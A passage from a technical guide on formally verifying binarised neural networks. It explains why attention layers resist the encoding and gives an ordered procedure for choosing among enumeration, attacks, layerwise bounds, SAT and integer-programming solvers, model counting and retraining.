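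Attention, the step that determines which earlier words a language model uses, doesn't fit the rule even with two-valued signals, because it multiplies activations by other activations. The score for two vectors of 64 signals would be a count of the places where they agree, but the solver would need a new variable for each of the 64 comparisons, for every pair of words. The softmax function then turns the scores into real-valued proportions, which the model uses to average further signals.

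Yang and colleagues name large binarised vision and language models as a goal for future work. Their own tests used images of 100 pixels. A developer could apply the present methods to a small, fully binarised classifier that screens a language model's inputs, but a proof about the classifier would not cover the language model's answers.

### Choose a method

The following order puts the cheap steps first:

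1. **Count the permitted inputs.** At a million evaluations a second, a program can check ten billion inputs in under three hours. This also gives an exact count of the violations.
2. **Run an attack for a few minutes.** If it finds a counterexample, the property is false and no solver is needed.
3. **Bound the neurons layer by layer.** If 25 or fewer remain undecided in the first layer, try all their output patterns.
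4. **Match the solver to the inputs.** For two-valued or coarsely rounded inputs, use a SAT solver that handles threshold rules directly. For pixels with 256 levels, or a limit on the total change, use integer programming with layerwise bounds. For a few continuous inputs, consider star sets.
5. **Ask for a count only if the decision depends on it.** Use a decision diagram for narrow layers and a small region, and an approximate counter otherwise. If violations are common, random sampling is enough.
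6. **Decide early whether a certificate is required.** If it is, choose Yang and colleagues' solver from the start, because MiniSatCS produces no proofs to check.
7. **If nothing finishes, retrain.** Fewer connections and lower thresholds help most, but accuracy and robustness have to be measured again.

Several signs suggest that a query will not finish. One is that almost every second-layer neuron is still undecided after the bounding step. Another is a clause formula with hundreds of millions of variables, which a user can predict from τ(n − τ + 1) before building it. A third, in an integer program, is that the upper bound on the wrong class's lead stays far above zero while the number of open nodes keeps growing.

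As with decision diagrams, the best way to predict whether a query will take too long is to run a series of easier ones first. If each increase in the limit multiplies the time by ten, a query that takes one minute will take 100 minutes after two more increases. The largest limit proved before the queries become too slow is still a valid result, and it may be enough for the device in question.
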